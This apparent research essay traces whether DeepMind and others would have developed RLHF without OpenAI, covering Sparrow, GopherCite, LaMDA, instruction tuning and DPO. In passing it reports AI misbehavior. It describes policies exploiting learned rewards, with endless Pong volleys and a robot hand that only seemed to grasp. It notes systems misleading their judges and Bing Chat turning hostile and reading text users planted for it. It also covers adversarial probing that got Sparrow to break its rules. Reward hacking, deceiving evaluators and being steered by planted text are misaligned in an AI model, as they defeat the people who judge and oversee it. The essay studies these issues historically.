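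To illustrate with invented numbers, a user who takes about seven hours to read a 100,000-word novel would need nearly 14,000 hours to compare 1,000 pairs of novels. Reading a 2,000-word report on each novel instead would take about 280 hours. The reports can replace the novels only if they are accurate, so the assistant has to learn its job first.

The reports also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them deals with pacing, the novelist can let the pacing get worse without lowering its score. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the judging while another looks for anything missing.

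The 2018 agenda leaves open whether mistakes would build up from one round to the next. Suppose each round adds errors to 2 percent of the judgments and passes on all the earlier errors. After ten rounds, the total is about 20 percent. If people and assistants catch half of the inherited errors each time, the total never goes above 4 percent, because at that level each round removes as many errors as it adds. The method's prospects depend heavily on which of these cases is closer to the truth, and in 2018 nobody had measured that.

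The agenda also contains a mathematical analogy. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent proposes a behavior x and the user checks it, which resembles the statement

there is an x such that φ(x) is true,

where φ stands for the user's check. With one assistant, the problem resembles

there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y) is true.

The agent proposes x, the assistant replies with y, and the user judges them together. Each further assistant adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Almost every statement mathematicians care about has this form with finitely many alternations, so the method could in principle cover a very wide range of problems. But the analogy assumes that the user's check is reliable, which is the main difficulty in practice.

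### OpenAI's proposals from the same year

In 2018, OpenAI researchers published two other ways to judge work that is too hard for a person to judge unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in May. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in October, a month before DeepMind published its agenda.

Debate works only if telling the truth is the better way to win over the human judge. Leike and colleagues wanted evidence that this holds for claims that are hard to check, and that a person could still judge fairly if the debaters were more persuasive than people.

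Amplification is closest to the decomposition that Christiano described in his defense of RLHF. To explain its use of smaller questions, Leike and colleagues ask how many pineapples there are in Denmark. The system asks how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long a pineapple is stored. If the answers are 6 million people, two pineapples and one week, then the estimate is

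6,000,000 × 2 ÷ 52 = about 231,000 pineapples.

A new model can then learn to give that answer directly, and people can use it to help with harder questions.

| Proposal | How AI helps the person | What the person judges | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Two agents argue against each other | Which agent made the better case | It is easier to argue for the truth than for a lie |
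| Amplification | Copies of the model answer smaller questions | How to split the question and combine the answers | Hard questions break down into easier ones |
| Recursive reward modeling | An earlier agent reports on the work | Which piece of work is better | Judging is easier than doing, and easier still with reports |

Leike and colleagues describe their proposal as a form of amplification that uses reward modeling instead of the imitation used by Christiano's team. They took the mathematical analogy from the debate paper and their main evidence that reward models work from the two papers written with OpenAI. Christiano, Irving and Amodei gave them detailed feedback on the draft. They added mostly organization and detail: a list of challenges with possible remedies, ways to establish trust in a trained agent, and an argument for why reward modeling could tie these problems together.

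By the definitions used for other teams, this makes the agenda downstream. But DeepMind's researchers also brought their own ideas. Everitt and Legg had co-written a 2017 paper on agents with corrupted reward signals. In June 2018, Leike and several colleagues had posted a method that learned a reward from examples of a completed task and used it to train an agent to follow written instructions in simple grid worlds. So some of DeepMind's work on learned rewards didn't rely on people comparing clips, and it would be surprising if all of it had depended on OpenAI.

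### Irving and Leike change places

Researchers moved between the two laboratories in both directions. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano writes that Irving moved to DeepMind after the first language-model project, which finished in 2019. Irving isn't an author of the 2020 paper on summaries, so he probably left in late 2019 or early 2020. Leike, who came from DeepMind, took over Irving's old team at OpenAI at the start of 2021, when Christiano left.

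Because Leike moved to OpenAI, it was the first to try some of the ideas in DeepMind's agenda. Before Christiano left, his team had begun working on simple settings in which people needed AI systems to solve parts of a task. This led to a 2021 paper on summarizing whole books, by Leike, Christiano and others. The model summarized short passages and then summarized the summaries, so people could judge passages without reading the book. In 2022, Leike and others at OpenAI reported that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries. An assistant that reports on the quality of a long text is very close to the agenda's novel-writing example.

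Irving, meanwhile, built up a similar program at DeepMind. By July 2022 he led its scalable alignment team, according to *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), an interview about three papers Irving had co-written. One used a language model to search for inputs that make another language model misbehave, another measured how uncertain reward models are, and the third described GopherCite, a system that supports its answers with quotations.

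| Idea in the 2018 agenda | Later work | Laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split a long task so that people can judge the parts | Summaries of whole books, 2021 | OpenAI |
| Have an assistant point out flaws | Model-written critiques, 2022 | OpenAI |
| Search for inputs that cause failures | One language model attacking another, 2022 | DeepMind |
| Hold back when unsure | GopherCite, 2022 | DeepMind |
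| Give the reward model instructions in plain language | Sparrow's written rules, 2022 | DeepMind |

DeepMind published little on training language models with human preferences between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021. The September 2022 paper on its dialogue agent Sparrow cites OpenAI's preference papers on text from 2019 onward. The only earlier DeepMind work in its reference list that trained a language model on human preferences is GopherCite, from March 2022. The DeepMind papers it cites from 2021 deal with other topics, such as making language models less toxic and the harms they might cause. A reference list leaves out unpublished experiments, but three years is a long time for a laboratory to have nothing to cite on a method its own researchers had proposed to scale up.

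DeepMind also had no published language model of GPT-3's size until it announced Gopher in December 2021, a year and a half after GPT-3 (DeepMind, 2021). Gopher has 280 billion parameters, according to InfoQ (2022), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. DeepMind could make it hold a conversation without human comparisons by putting a written example of a good conversation before the user's question.

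### GopherCite

DeepMind published GopherCite on March 16, 2022, the same month as InstructGPT. In the announcement, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) wrote that "raw" language models like Gopher did not meet DeepMind's standards for safe deployment, partly because Gopher could make up convincing nonsense that users would notice only by checking every claim.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that answers a question and adds a quotation as evidence. The model marks its quotation with a special syntax, so a program can confirm that the words appear in the source exactly as quoted. People then judge whether the quotation supports the answer, which a program can't easily do.

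This is a practical way to make answers easier to judge than to produce. A person who knows nothing about a subject can often tell whether a passage supports a claim.

DeepMind trained a reward model on these judgments and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. The system can also write several answers and show the one with the highest score, which the researchers call reranking. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of such systems, describes this preference training as the step that separates GopherCite from Gopher.

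The reward model also lets GopherCite decline to answer when its best answer scores below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it would answer a question whose best answer scores 0.9 and say it doesn't know when the best answer scores 0.3. Raising the threshold makes the remaining answers more reliable but leaves more questions unanswered.

DeepMind evaluated GopherCite again for the Sparrow paper. GopherCite wrote 16 answers to each question and gave the one with the highest score. On 121 questions, people judged 59 percent of its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation. Because there were so few questions, the 90 percent interval is wide, from about 52 to 66 percent.

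OpenAI had published a similar system, WebGPT, in December 2021. It searched the web, quoted what it found, and learned from human feedback. GopherCite followed three months later, which was too soon for DeepMind to have read about WebGPT, collected about 23,000 comparisons of GopherCite's answers, and trained the system. DeepMind probably started its project independently. But the team included Irving, who had already done preference training on language models at OpenAI.

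### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

Sparrow extended GopherCite's single answers to conversation. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They prompted it with a hand-written example conversation that showed it how to behave, and used this prompted version as their baseline.

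They then wrote 23 rules in plain English, after reading earlier research on harmful language and consulting an in-house lawyer on legal, medical and financial advice.

| Kind of rule | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotypes | 2 | No harmful generalizations about groups of people |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | No threats |
| Pretending to be human | 4 | No claims to have feelings or a body |
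| Misinformation | 7 | No financial advice |
| General harm | 1 | No statements that could harm the user or anyone else |
| Helpfulness | 4 | No unnecessary repetition |

Paid participants from an online platform judged Sparrow in two ways. In the preference task, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of two to five replies. In the probing task, they received one rule and tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, then said whether it had. All were native English speakers in the United Kingdom with at least an undergraduate degree. Even so, when choosing among three replies, they agreed on the best one only 67 percent of the time.

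DeepMind trained two kinds of reward model on these judgments by fine-tuning the last 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers. The preference models used the formula from the 2017 paper, extended to several options as OpenAI had done in 2019. They were trained on 73,273 comparisons, 23,412 of which came from GopherCite. OpenAI's 2020 summarization work had used 64,832. The rule model took a conversation and one of the rules as input and estimated the probability that Sparrow had followed that rule. Its training data came from ordinary conversations and from the probing tasks, in which people held 14,576 conversations.

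Sparrow can also search Google. It writes a search query, receives a fragment of up to 500 characters from a web page, and uses it to write a reply. People saw the fragment next to the reply and judged whether the reply was plausible and whether the fragment supported it.

To answer a user, the full system writes eight replies, four with search results and four without. It gives each of them a score and shows the best one. The score is

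e^P ÷ (e^P + e^A) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₂₃)^(1/23),

where P is the reply's preference score, A is the average preference score, and each r is the probability that Sparrow has followed one of the rules. Suppose A is 0. A reply with a preference score of 1 that follows every rule gets 0.73. Another has a preference score of 2 but only a 1 percent chance of having followed one of the rules. It gets 0.88 × 0.82 = 0.72, so the first reply wins narrowly. If the second reply's preference score were 2.2, it would win. The scores are invented, but they show that the formula does not treat a rule as an absolute limit. A reply that people like enough can make up for breaking one.

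For reinforcement learning, the researchers used a similar reward that combined the preference score with the average rule score and a small penalty for length. They trained Sparrow partly on conversations in which it generated both the user's and the agent's turns. Some of these conversations began with questions that a language model had written to provoke bad answers. The researchers used a version of the learning algorithm that DeepMind had published in 2016 and that the 2017 paper had used for Atari.

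### What Sparrow achieved

In conversations that called for facts, people judged 78 percent of the replies Sparrow gave with evidence, about 172 of 220, to be plausible and supported by that evidence. Glaese and colleagues call their uncertainty of 2.8 points a 90 percent interval, but it is one standard error. A 90 percent interval for 220 replies is about 4.6 points on either side, or 73 to 83 percent.

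| System | Plausible and supported | Replies with evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted Chinchilla, always searching | 61% | 1,983 |
| Prompted Chinchilla, best of eight | 71% | 345 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of eight | 76% | 364 |
| Sparrow, best of eight | 78% | 220 |

Most of the gain over the first system in the table came from generating several replies and using the reward models to choose one. The two-point difference between supervised fine-tuning and Sparrow is well within the margin of error. On GopherCite's own test of 121 questions, a version of Sparrow that always searched scored 54 percent, about as well as GopherCite's 59 percent, though people preferred Sparrow's answers 63 percent of the time.

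A supported reply can still be false, since the web page it relies on may be wrong. Some of the Sparrow researchers checked the facts in 100 ordinary conversations with the system and rated about 80 percent of its answers true or mostly true. They added that it would not be difficult to get a wrong answer from Sparrow deliberately.

When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. The test covered 18 of the 23 rules, omitting the general one and the four about helpfulness. Glaese and colleagues give the 8 percent figure in their abstract, introduction and conclusion without the number of conversations behind it, so its precision is hard to judge. The 14,576 probing conversations used to train the rule model were separate from this test. People held them with many earlier versions of the system, and violation rates for single rules ranged from 8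 to 41 percent.

Training did not reduce violations of some rules included in the average, namely those on medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, insults and microaggressions (subtle slights against a group). To protect participants' well-being, the researchers had collected less data on these rules. They also suspected that Sparrow could find a web page to support almost any medical claim.

Preference training alone made the system break rules more often, because people sometimes preferred a reply that broke one. Adding the rule scores and the hostile practice questions lowered the rate. Sparrow also became more likely to give stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions about people. Its bias score on one standard test rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. The rules could not prevent this, because each answer may look harmless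 and the bias appears only across many of them.

The written rules are Sparrow's clearest advance over OpenAI's work. The researchers collected 1,078 conversations with the prompted model. In half of them, people tried to make it break a particular rule, and in the other half they tried to make it say anything harmful. When other people judged the conversations, they agreed more about whether the model had broken any of the specific rules (0.53) than about whether it had been harmful in general (0.37), on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Given one bad conversation and one good one, a reward model trained on specific rules ranked them correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a model trained only to spot harm in general.

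### How much of the agenda Sparrow carried out

Glaese and colleagues cite the 2018 agenda alongside debate and amplification, and say they chose conversation partly to prepare for using it to supervise AI. They illustrate the idea with their own discussion of Sparrow's reply to a user who wanted help finding a boyfriend. One author objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman, then agreed that it hadn't after another author pointed this out. A different author noticed that Sparrow had said it was "clearly not a male", which wrongly suggested that it might have some other gender. The researchers think capable dialogue agents could eventually make such corrections and help people reach better judgments.

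Sparrow did not use recursive reward modeling. People judged its answers with the help of search evidence, a simple form of the assistance Leike had in mind, but they had no other trained agent to criticize those answers. The researchers say their methods only deal with harms that people can detect without much help. OpenAI's book summaries had come closer to the recursive approach a year earlier.

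DeepMind never released Sparrow as a product. Glaese and colleagues presented it as research to build on, and wrote that the rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". They also wanted users and affected groups to have a say in the rules, which people inside the company had mostly written. Some of their results were also good reasons to wait, such as the lack of progress on medical and legal advice. Even with an 8 percent failure rate, a chatbot that had a million conversations a day would break a rule about 800 times a day if users tried to make it do so in one conversation out of a hundred.

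These reasons explain why the researchers thought Sparrow wasn't ready, but they don't show what DeepMind's managers would have done without OpenAI. A company can hold back a system because it is flawed or because no competitor is selling one. DeepMind published Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out, so it had not yet seen how many people wanted a chatbot.

### What Sparrow says about DeepMind without OpenAI

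Sparrow took a lot from work at OpenAI and Anthropic, although all 34 of its authors were at DeepMind. The researchers credit OpenAI's summarization paper for the cycle of collecting judgments and retraining, and OpenAI's 2019 paper for the form of the preference model. They borrowed the division into helpful, honest and harmless from Anthropic, replacing "honest" with "correct". Deep Ganguli, an author of Anthropic's 2022 paper on RLHF, commented on the draft.

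Irving supervised the project with two colleagues and worked on search, data collection and evaluation. The paper doesn't list him among those who designed and built the reward models or the reinforcement learning, so by 2022 DeepMind had other people who could do that work, though some of them may have learned it from him.

The links to DeepMind's earlier work are weaker. None of the agenda's six authors is an author of GopherCite or Sparrow. Four of the people they thanked in 2018 worked on Sparrow (Vlad Firoiu, Jonathan Uesato, Iason Gabriel and Irving), but Irving was still at OpenAI when he commented on the agenda. Toby Pohlen, who had co-written the 2018 Atari paper, helped with the software that ran the models. This shows some continuity, but not a team steadily carrying out its own plan.

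Sparrow therefore counts as downstream of OpenAI's work, so we can't use its date to cap how long the delay would have been without OpenAI. But if OpenAI had published its research and never released ChatGPT, DeepMind would still have had an RLHF chatbot by September 2022, trained with human preferences, rules and search evidence. GopherCite could not have depended on the InstructGPT paper, since both appeared in the same month.

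It is harder to say whether DeepMind would have applied human feedback to language models if OpenAI had done none of this work. DeepMind's slow progress from 2019 to 2021 suggests that it might have taken a long time. The agenda recommended games, and DeepMind published no preference training on text until after it hired Irving. But it published GopherCite only three months after announcing Gopher. A lack of large language models may have held DeepMind back more than a lack of interest in human feedback. If so, the delay without OpenAI depends mostly on when DeepMind would have built a model like Gopher.

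DeepMind gained Irving, an experienced leader for this work, from OpenAI, but it also lost Leike, the first author of its agenda, to OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Leike might have stayed at DeepMind and tried the book summaries there. Irving would have been working somewhere else from 2017, possibly on the same problem. I put more weight on Irving's move because by then he had already built the system that DeepMind lacked, while Leike had published a proposal and experiments on games.

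Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. By 2025, everyone there had seen ChatGPT succeed, so their work from 2025 and 2026 is very weak evidence of what DeepMind would have done without that success.

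## Whether simpler methods would have done the same job

Eight months before DeepMind published Sparrow, Google had a chatbot that its researchers had trained on people's ratings without reinforcement learning. This chatbot is a good test of a claim Christiano made in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought that if people had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that "other hackier alternatives work just as well".

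### LaMDA ranked its answers

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) started from a language model with 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with it, and five other people marked separately whether each reply was sensible, specific, and interesting. If a user says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is sensible but not specific. The researchers needed more than one mark because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70 percent on sensibleness. People labeled another 8,000 conversations for safety, including some in which they had tried to provoke harmful replies.

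The model then learned to predict these marks. When a user writes something, LaMDA generates several replies and drops any whose predicted safety is below a threshold. It shows the remaining reply with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

Suppose a plain reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.2, and a livelier one has 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5. With the first probability given triple weight, the plain reply wins by 3.55 to 3.4. The livelier reply would win if all three probabilities counted equally.

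Google also used the predicted marks to filter its training data. LaMDA scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from its original training text, and Google trained it further on the best 800,000. Separately, crowdworkers looked up LaMDA's factual claims and rewrote its replies to match what they found, and the model learned to imitate both steps.

People judged 92.3 percent of the final LaMDA system's replies sensible. Thoppilan and colleagues thought that a model without LaMDA's extra training on labels might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to match it. Of the replies that made claims about the world, 73.2 percent had support in a known source. Making the model larger did little for safety unless the researchers also trained it on the safety labels. All the labels together came to less than 0.001 percent of the original training data. LaMDA still had faults, such as repeatedly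 promising to answer a question later or inventing details about the user.

LaMDA had human judgments and a learned scorer much like a reward model. It lacked only the last step of RLHF, training the policy to score well.

That step matters because choosing among replies has a limited effect. If the model writes 16 replies and shows the best, no reply can become more than 16 times as likely as before, however high its score. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and can make an answer thousands of times more likely. Choosing also takes 16 times as much computing for every reply, while reinforcement learning is done once, during training.

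The limit affects safety too. Suppose a model answers a hostile question badly half the time, and a perfect filter removes the bad answers. The chance that all 16 are bad is

0.5^16 = 1 in 65,536.

A filter works well on a model that already behaves fairly well. If the model answers badly 95 percent of the time, there is a 44 percent chance that all 16 sampled answers are bad, which leaves the chatbot with nothing to show.

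### Supervised training on many tasks

In 2021, several groups tried an even simpler method called instruction tuning. They took existing collections of questions and answers, phrased each task as an instruction, and trained a model to imitate the correct answers. Nobody judged the model's own answers. The groups hoped the model would learn to follow instructions in general, including for tasks it had never seen.

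In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) turned instructions that researchers had written for crowdworkers into 61 tasks with 193,000 examples. A small model trained on some of the tasks did 19 percent better on the others when it was given their instructions, but it was still far below the study's estimate of what was possible. People who read the same instructions got more than 96 percent of answers right.

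In September 2021, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google applied the idea to the untuned LaMDA model in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They used 62 datasets and wrote ten phrasings of the instructions for each. They always tested the resulting model, FLAN, on a type of task they had left out of its training. Without any worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests. The extra training took about 60 hours on Google's specialized chips, but it made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped little with tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence.

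*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reported a similar result from outside the big companies a month later. Its 11-billion-parameter model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 tests, although GPT-3 is about 16 times larger. Volunteers at 24 institutions in eight countries wrote the instructions used to train it. Evidently, a lack of money or staff was not much of an obstacle to instruction tuning.

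*How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) compares FLAN with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These are scores out of 100 with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | Untuned LaMDA | FLAN | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer questions about a passage | 22.7 | 80.0 | 78.2 |
| The same, with some unanswerable questions | 11.1 | 44.2 | 76.5 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 33.3 | 53.4 | 69.5 |
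| Decide whether two questions mean the same | 34.9 | 75.9 | 81.6 |
| Decide whether a film review is positive | 76.9 | 94.3 | 92.5 |

FLAN closed most of the gap with OpenAI's model on three of the five tasks. The rest of the gap may have nothing to do with RLHF, because OpenAI's model started from a newer base model.

Unlike these tasks, most of what people asked GPT-3 to do had no right answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of the requests they studied, and classification and question answering about 18 percent. To compare the methods on real requests, they trained the full-size GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's data and, separately, on about a million from T0's. They also tried a simpler method, adding text before the user's request to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour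 looking for the best text.

By the formula from the 2017 paper, each preference rate corresponds to a gap between scores:

| InstructGPT against | People preferred InstructGPT | Gap between scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 85% | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0's data | 79% | 1.32 |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN's data | 78% | 1.27 |
| GPT-3 with the added text | 71% | 0.90 |

A prompt that took an hour or two to write closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Two versions of GPT-3 trained on a million examples of academic tasks each closed about a quarter. OpenAI ran this comparison on requests that customers had sent to its own models, which probably favored InstructGPT. The choice of training examples also mattered a lot. GPT-3 did better than either academic version when OpenAI trained it to imitate answers that contractors had written for this kind of request, and reinforcement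 learning improved it again.

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI sold two models in 2022 that came close to a direct test. According to the OpenAI documentation reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), text-davinci-002 learned by imitating answers that people had written and model-written answers that people had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF instead, and released it days before ChatGPT.

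Christiano called the difference between them modest, based on comparisons he had seen. He thought it mattered much more to ChatGPT's success that OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users and that anyone could easily try it.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, on nine kinds of language task. They found the two about equal on most tasks, but text-davinci-003 was worse at judging sentiment and at matching sentences by meaning. The matching result is puzzling, since they also rank text-davinci-003 best at matching when the prompt contains no examples. In one test, the models had to identify a reviewer's opinion of a particular laptop feature. With no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 86 percent right and text-davinci-003 got 82 percent. After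 the researchers altered what the reviews said about other features, the scores fell to 53 and 40 percent. Including three examples in the prompt was enough to remove the difference.

This gives Christiano some support, but RLHF trains a model to give answers that people prefer, which these tests don't measure. People who used the models disagreed about when the big improvement came. One commenter on his post, who had worked with the models most days for a year, saw it between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another had tried to hold interesting conversations with text-davinci-002, found them unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models, so even a careful comparison can't show that RLHF caused the whole difference.

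It is also debatable whether text-davinci-002 shows what a world without human feedback would look like, because OpenAI had already paid people to rate the model-written answers it learned from. Scale, in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, reserved the phrase "true" RLHF model for text-davinci-002's successor. One commenter argued that repeated training on a model's best-rated answers is itself a kind of reinforcement learning, though others found that use of the term confusing.

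### Bing Chat

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and users soon published conversations in which it was hostile to them. The LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* collected some of these. It expressed surprise at how bad the fine-tuning seemed, and described many of the failures as new or worse than ChatGPT's.

In a comment there, the writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had taken an early GPT-4 and hurriedly trained it on sample dialogues, with no RLHF. Habryka wrote in his argument with Christiano that, if Gwern was right, Bing Chat (internally called Sydney) showed what the next best method could do, and the result was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

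Gwern later updated his comment under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* to say it had "now been confirmed" that Bing Chat was a GPT-4 without RLHF. This is probably right, but it is his claim, and even if Microsoft did not use RLHF, it would still be unclear how good the training it did use was.

One commenter on Christiano's post thought Bing Chat's supervised training was poor. Bing Chat often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and the LaMDA of early 2022 did not, even though both were trained without reinforcement learning on a reward model. Good supervised training could apparently avoid at least that fault. Habryka agreed that bad data was a plausible explanation but was still skeptical, and he offered to bet that supervised training alone would leave Bing Chat with much more catastrophic failures than ChatGPT's.

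Bing Chat also differed from ChatGPT in other ways that could have caused problems. It ran on a newer model, and the post raised the concern that some failures are harder to remove from more capable models. It read web pages during conversations, and some users planted text for it to find. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of RLHF alone.

Habryka's side has a better argument, which is that two models can give similar answers on average but differ in their worst ones. Suppose that two chatbots do equally well on a test of 1,000 questions, but one abuses a user in one conversation out of 1,000 and the other in one out of 100,000. At a million conversations a day, these invented rates would produce 1,000 abusive conversations against 10, and the first chatbot would be far more likely to get bad press. A commenter guessed that RLHF helps mostly in this way, with a modest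 gain in good answers and a bigger reduction in bad ones. Gwern likewise warned that scores on tame tests are a poor guide to how a model will hold up once people try to break it. Ye and colleagues' results can't settle whether RLHF has this advantage.

### How much of RLHF later methods kept

Later researchers found ways to drop the reinforcement learning. *SuperHF* (2023) describes repeatedly training a model to imitate those of its own answers that a reward model scores highly. On a model with 7 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions, this method raised reward-model scores more than RLHF did. Generating 16 answers and keeping the best was competitive with both. Starting from the untuned model, RLHF produced no improvement, which suggests that the researchers' version of it wasn't very good, since OpenAI had got large gains. The comparison also relies on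 a reward model's scores, which a model can raise without giving answers that people like better.

Direct preference optimization, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model as well. It starts from the quantity that RLHF maximizes, the reward-model score minus β times the distance from the starting model. The policy that does best on this has a simple form. For any answer,

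score = β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) + c,

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The policy's own probabilities therefore imply a score for each answer. When two answers are compared, c cancels, and the 2017 formula gives the chance that a person prefers one of them. Training adjusts the policy until these chances fit the human comparisons.

With β at 1, suppose the model has become twice as likely to write answer A and half as likely to write answer B. The scores differ by ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.39, and the implied chance that a person prefers A is

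e^1.39 ÷ (e^1.39 + 1) = 80 percent.

The Stanford method is much easier to run than RLHF, but it is hard to argue that it would have existed without OpenAI, because it needs the same human comparisons and its derivation begins with the RLHF objective.

| Method | Do people judge answers? | Separate learned scorer? | Reinforcement learning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction tuning | No | No | No |
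| text-davinci-002 | Yes, ratings | None described | No |
| LaMDA | Yes, ratings | Yes, to choose replies | No |
| SuperHF | Yes | Yes, to choose training examples | No |
| Direct preference optimization | Yes, comparisons | No | No |
| RLHF | Yes, comparisons | Yes | Yes |

Every method in the table except instruction tuning relies on people's judgments of answers. Reinforcement learning is the part of RLHF that researchers have most often managed to replace. Companies have nevertheless kept RLHF, according to Lambert's 2026 textbook. This is some evidence that the simpler methods don't do everything it does, though companies also keep methods they have already built that add only a little.

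### A world with only the simpler methods

With simpler methods, ordinary users would probably have noticed a small loss of quality. Supervised training on good examples of what people ask for gave OpenAI much of its improvement over GPT-3, and LaMDA's replies were almost as good as crowdworkers' on some measures. Writing enough good examples would have been tedious. Habryka thought relying on them would also have made fine control harder, especially over controversial subjects, but another commenter thought written examples gave more detailed control. A company that could afford to generate several replies and choose one could have made up part of the loss.

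Safety could have suffered more. Filters and ranking reduced LaMDA's unsafe replies, but they can only choose from what the model already tends to write, and they are weakest when someone tries hard to make it misbehave. RLHF did not make models fully safe either. Ouyang and colleagues found small improvements over GPT-3 in toxicity and none in bias, and Sparrow's training worsened some of its biases. Without RLHF, companies would probably have released chatbots later, restricted them more, or accepted more embarrassing failures.

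Simpler methods would still have given alignment research some of what it needed. Recursive reward modeling and debate depend on learning from the judgments of people who get help from AI, and a system like LaMDA's could supply the learned scorer. Without any reinforcement learning, researchers could have tested whether an assistant's criticism improves people's ratings.

Simpler methods would have given researchers much less chance to study what happens when a policy trains hard against a reward model. A system that picks the best of 16 replies can exploit the scorer's mistakes only if one of its replies happens to do so. The endless Pong volleys and the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object came from policies trained for a long time against a learned reward. Christiano argues in his post that RLHF makes it much easier to produce realistic examples of AI systems that mislead or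 overpower the people judging them. Without it, he expects developers would have had "a thousand other hacks to try first", and each hack that removed a visible fault would have given them another reason to put off looking for the deeper ones.

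## How much later each result might have come

Two of OpenAI's four results had a rival result from outside OpenAI within three months. The closest outside work to the other two came later and drew partly on OpenAI's work. The gap in this table is the rival's publication month minus OpenAI's, so June to September 2017 counts as three months.

| Result | OpenAI's date | Closest outside work | Independent or downstream | Gap | What the gap limits | What it leaves open |
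| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep reinforcement learning from preference comparisons | June 2017, with DeepMind | Deep TAMER, September 2017 | Probably independent | 3 months | The delay to a deep network that learns from live human feedback | The delay to a reward model that learns from comparisons |
| Preference training of a language model | September 2019 | The Darmstadt summarizer, September 2019 | Independent | 0 months | The delay to a summarizer trained on a reward learned from people | The delay to a model that writes its own text |
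| The same at large scale | September 2020 | GopherCite, March 2022 | Downstream | 18 months | Nothing | When an independent team would have done it |
| Instruction-following assistant | March 2022 | Sparrow, September 2022 | Downstream | 6 months | Nothing | When an independent team would have done it |

Only an independent team's publication date can set an upper limit on the delay. GopherCite and Sparrow were not fully independent, because Geoffrey Irving, who worked on both, had come from OpenAI. Anthropic published its RLHF assistant between InstructGPT and Sparrow, but its founders also came from OpenAI, so using that date would shorten the gap without making it more informative.

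The gaps also depend on how strictly we define each result. In May 2018, Kreutzer's team had a model that estimated people's ratings of translations. If that counts as matching OpenAI's 2019 result, outsiders were 16 months ahead. If the result has to be a large pretrained model that writes its own text, the closest outside match is GopherCite, which came 30 months after OpenAI's. That 46-month difference is larger than any other uncertainty in the table.

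The assistant is a similar case. Google published LaMDA two months before InstructGPT and FLAN six months before. If a chatbot tuned on people's ratings counts as the same result, and LaMDA drew nothing from OpenAI's preference papers, then OpenAI's safety work didn't bring that result forward. But FLAN used GPT-3 as a baseline, so OpenAI probably influenced Google's work on instruction tuning even if its safety team didn't.

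### How far apart independent discoverers usually are

Sociologists of science have long asked whether someone else would have made the same discovery. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's short summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any single inventor and is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know it in advance.

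Robert Merton compiled a list of 264 cases in 1961, and Dean Simonton one of 579 in 1979. Bikard (2013) points out in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* that all three lists relied on historians' accounts. He also describes the economist Jacob Schmookler's objection that such lists confuse a type of invention with a particular one. Henry, Morse, Steinheil, and Cooke and Wheatstone all built an electric telegraph, but they didn't build the same telegraph. "Preference training of a language model" is likewise a type of invention, which different groups could carry out in different ways.

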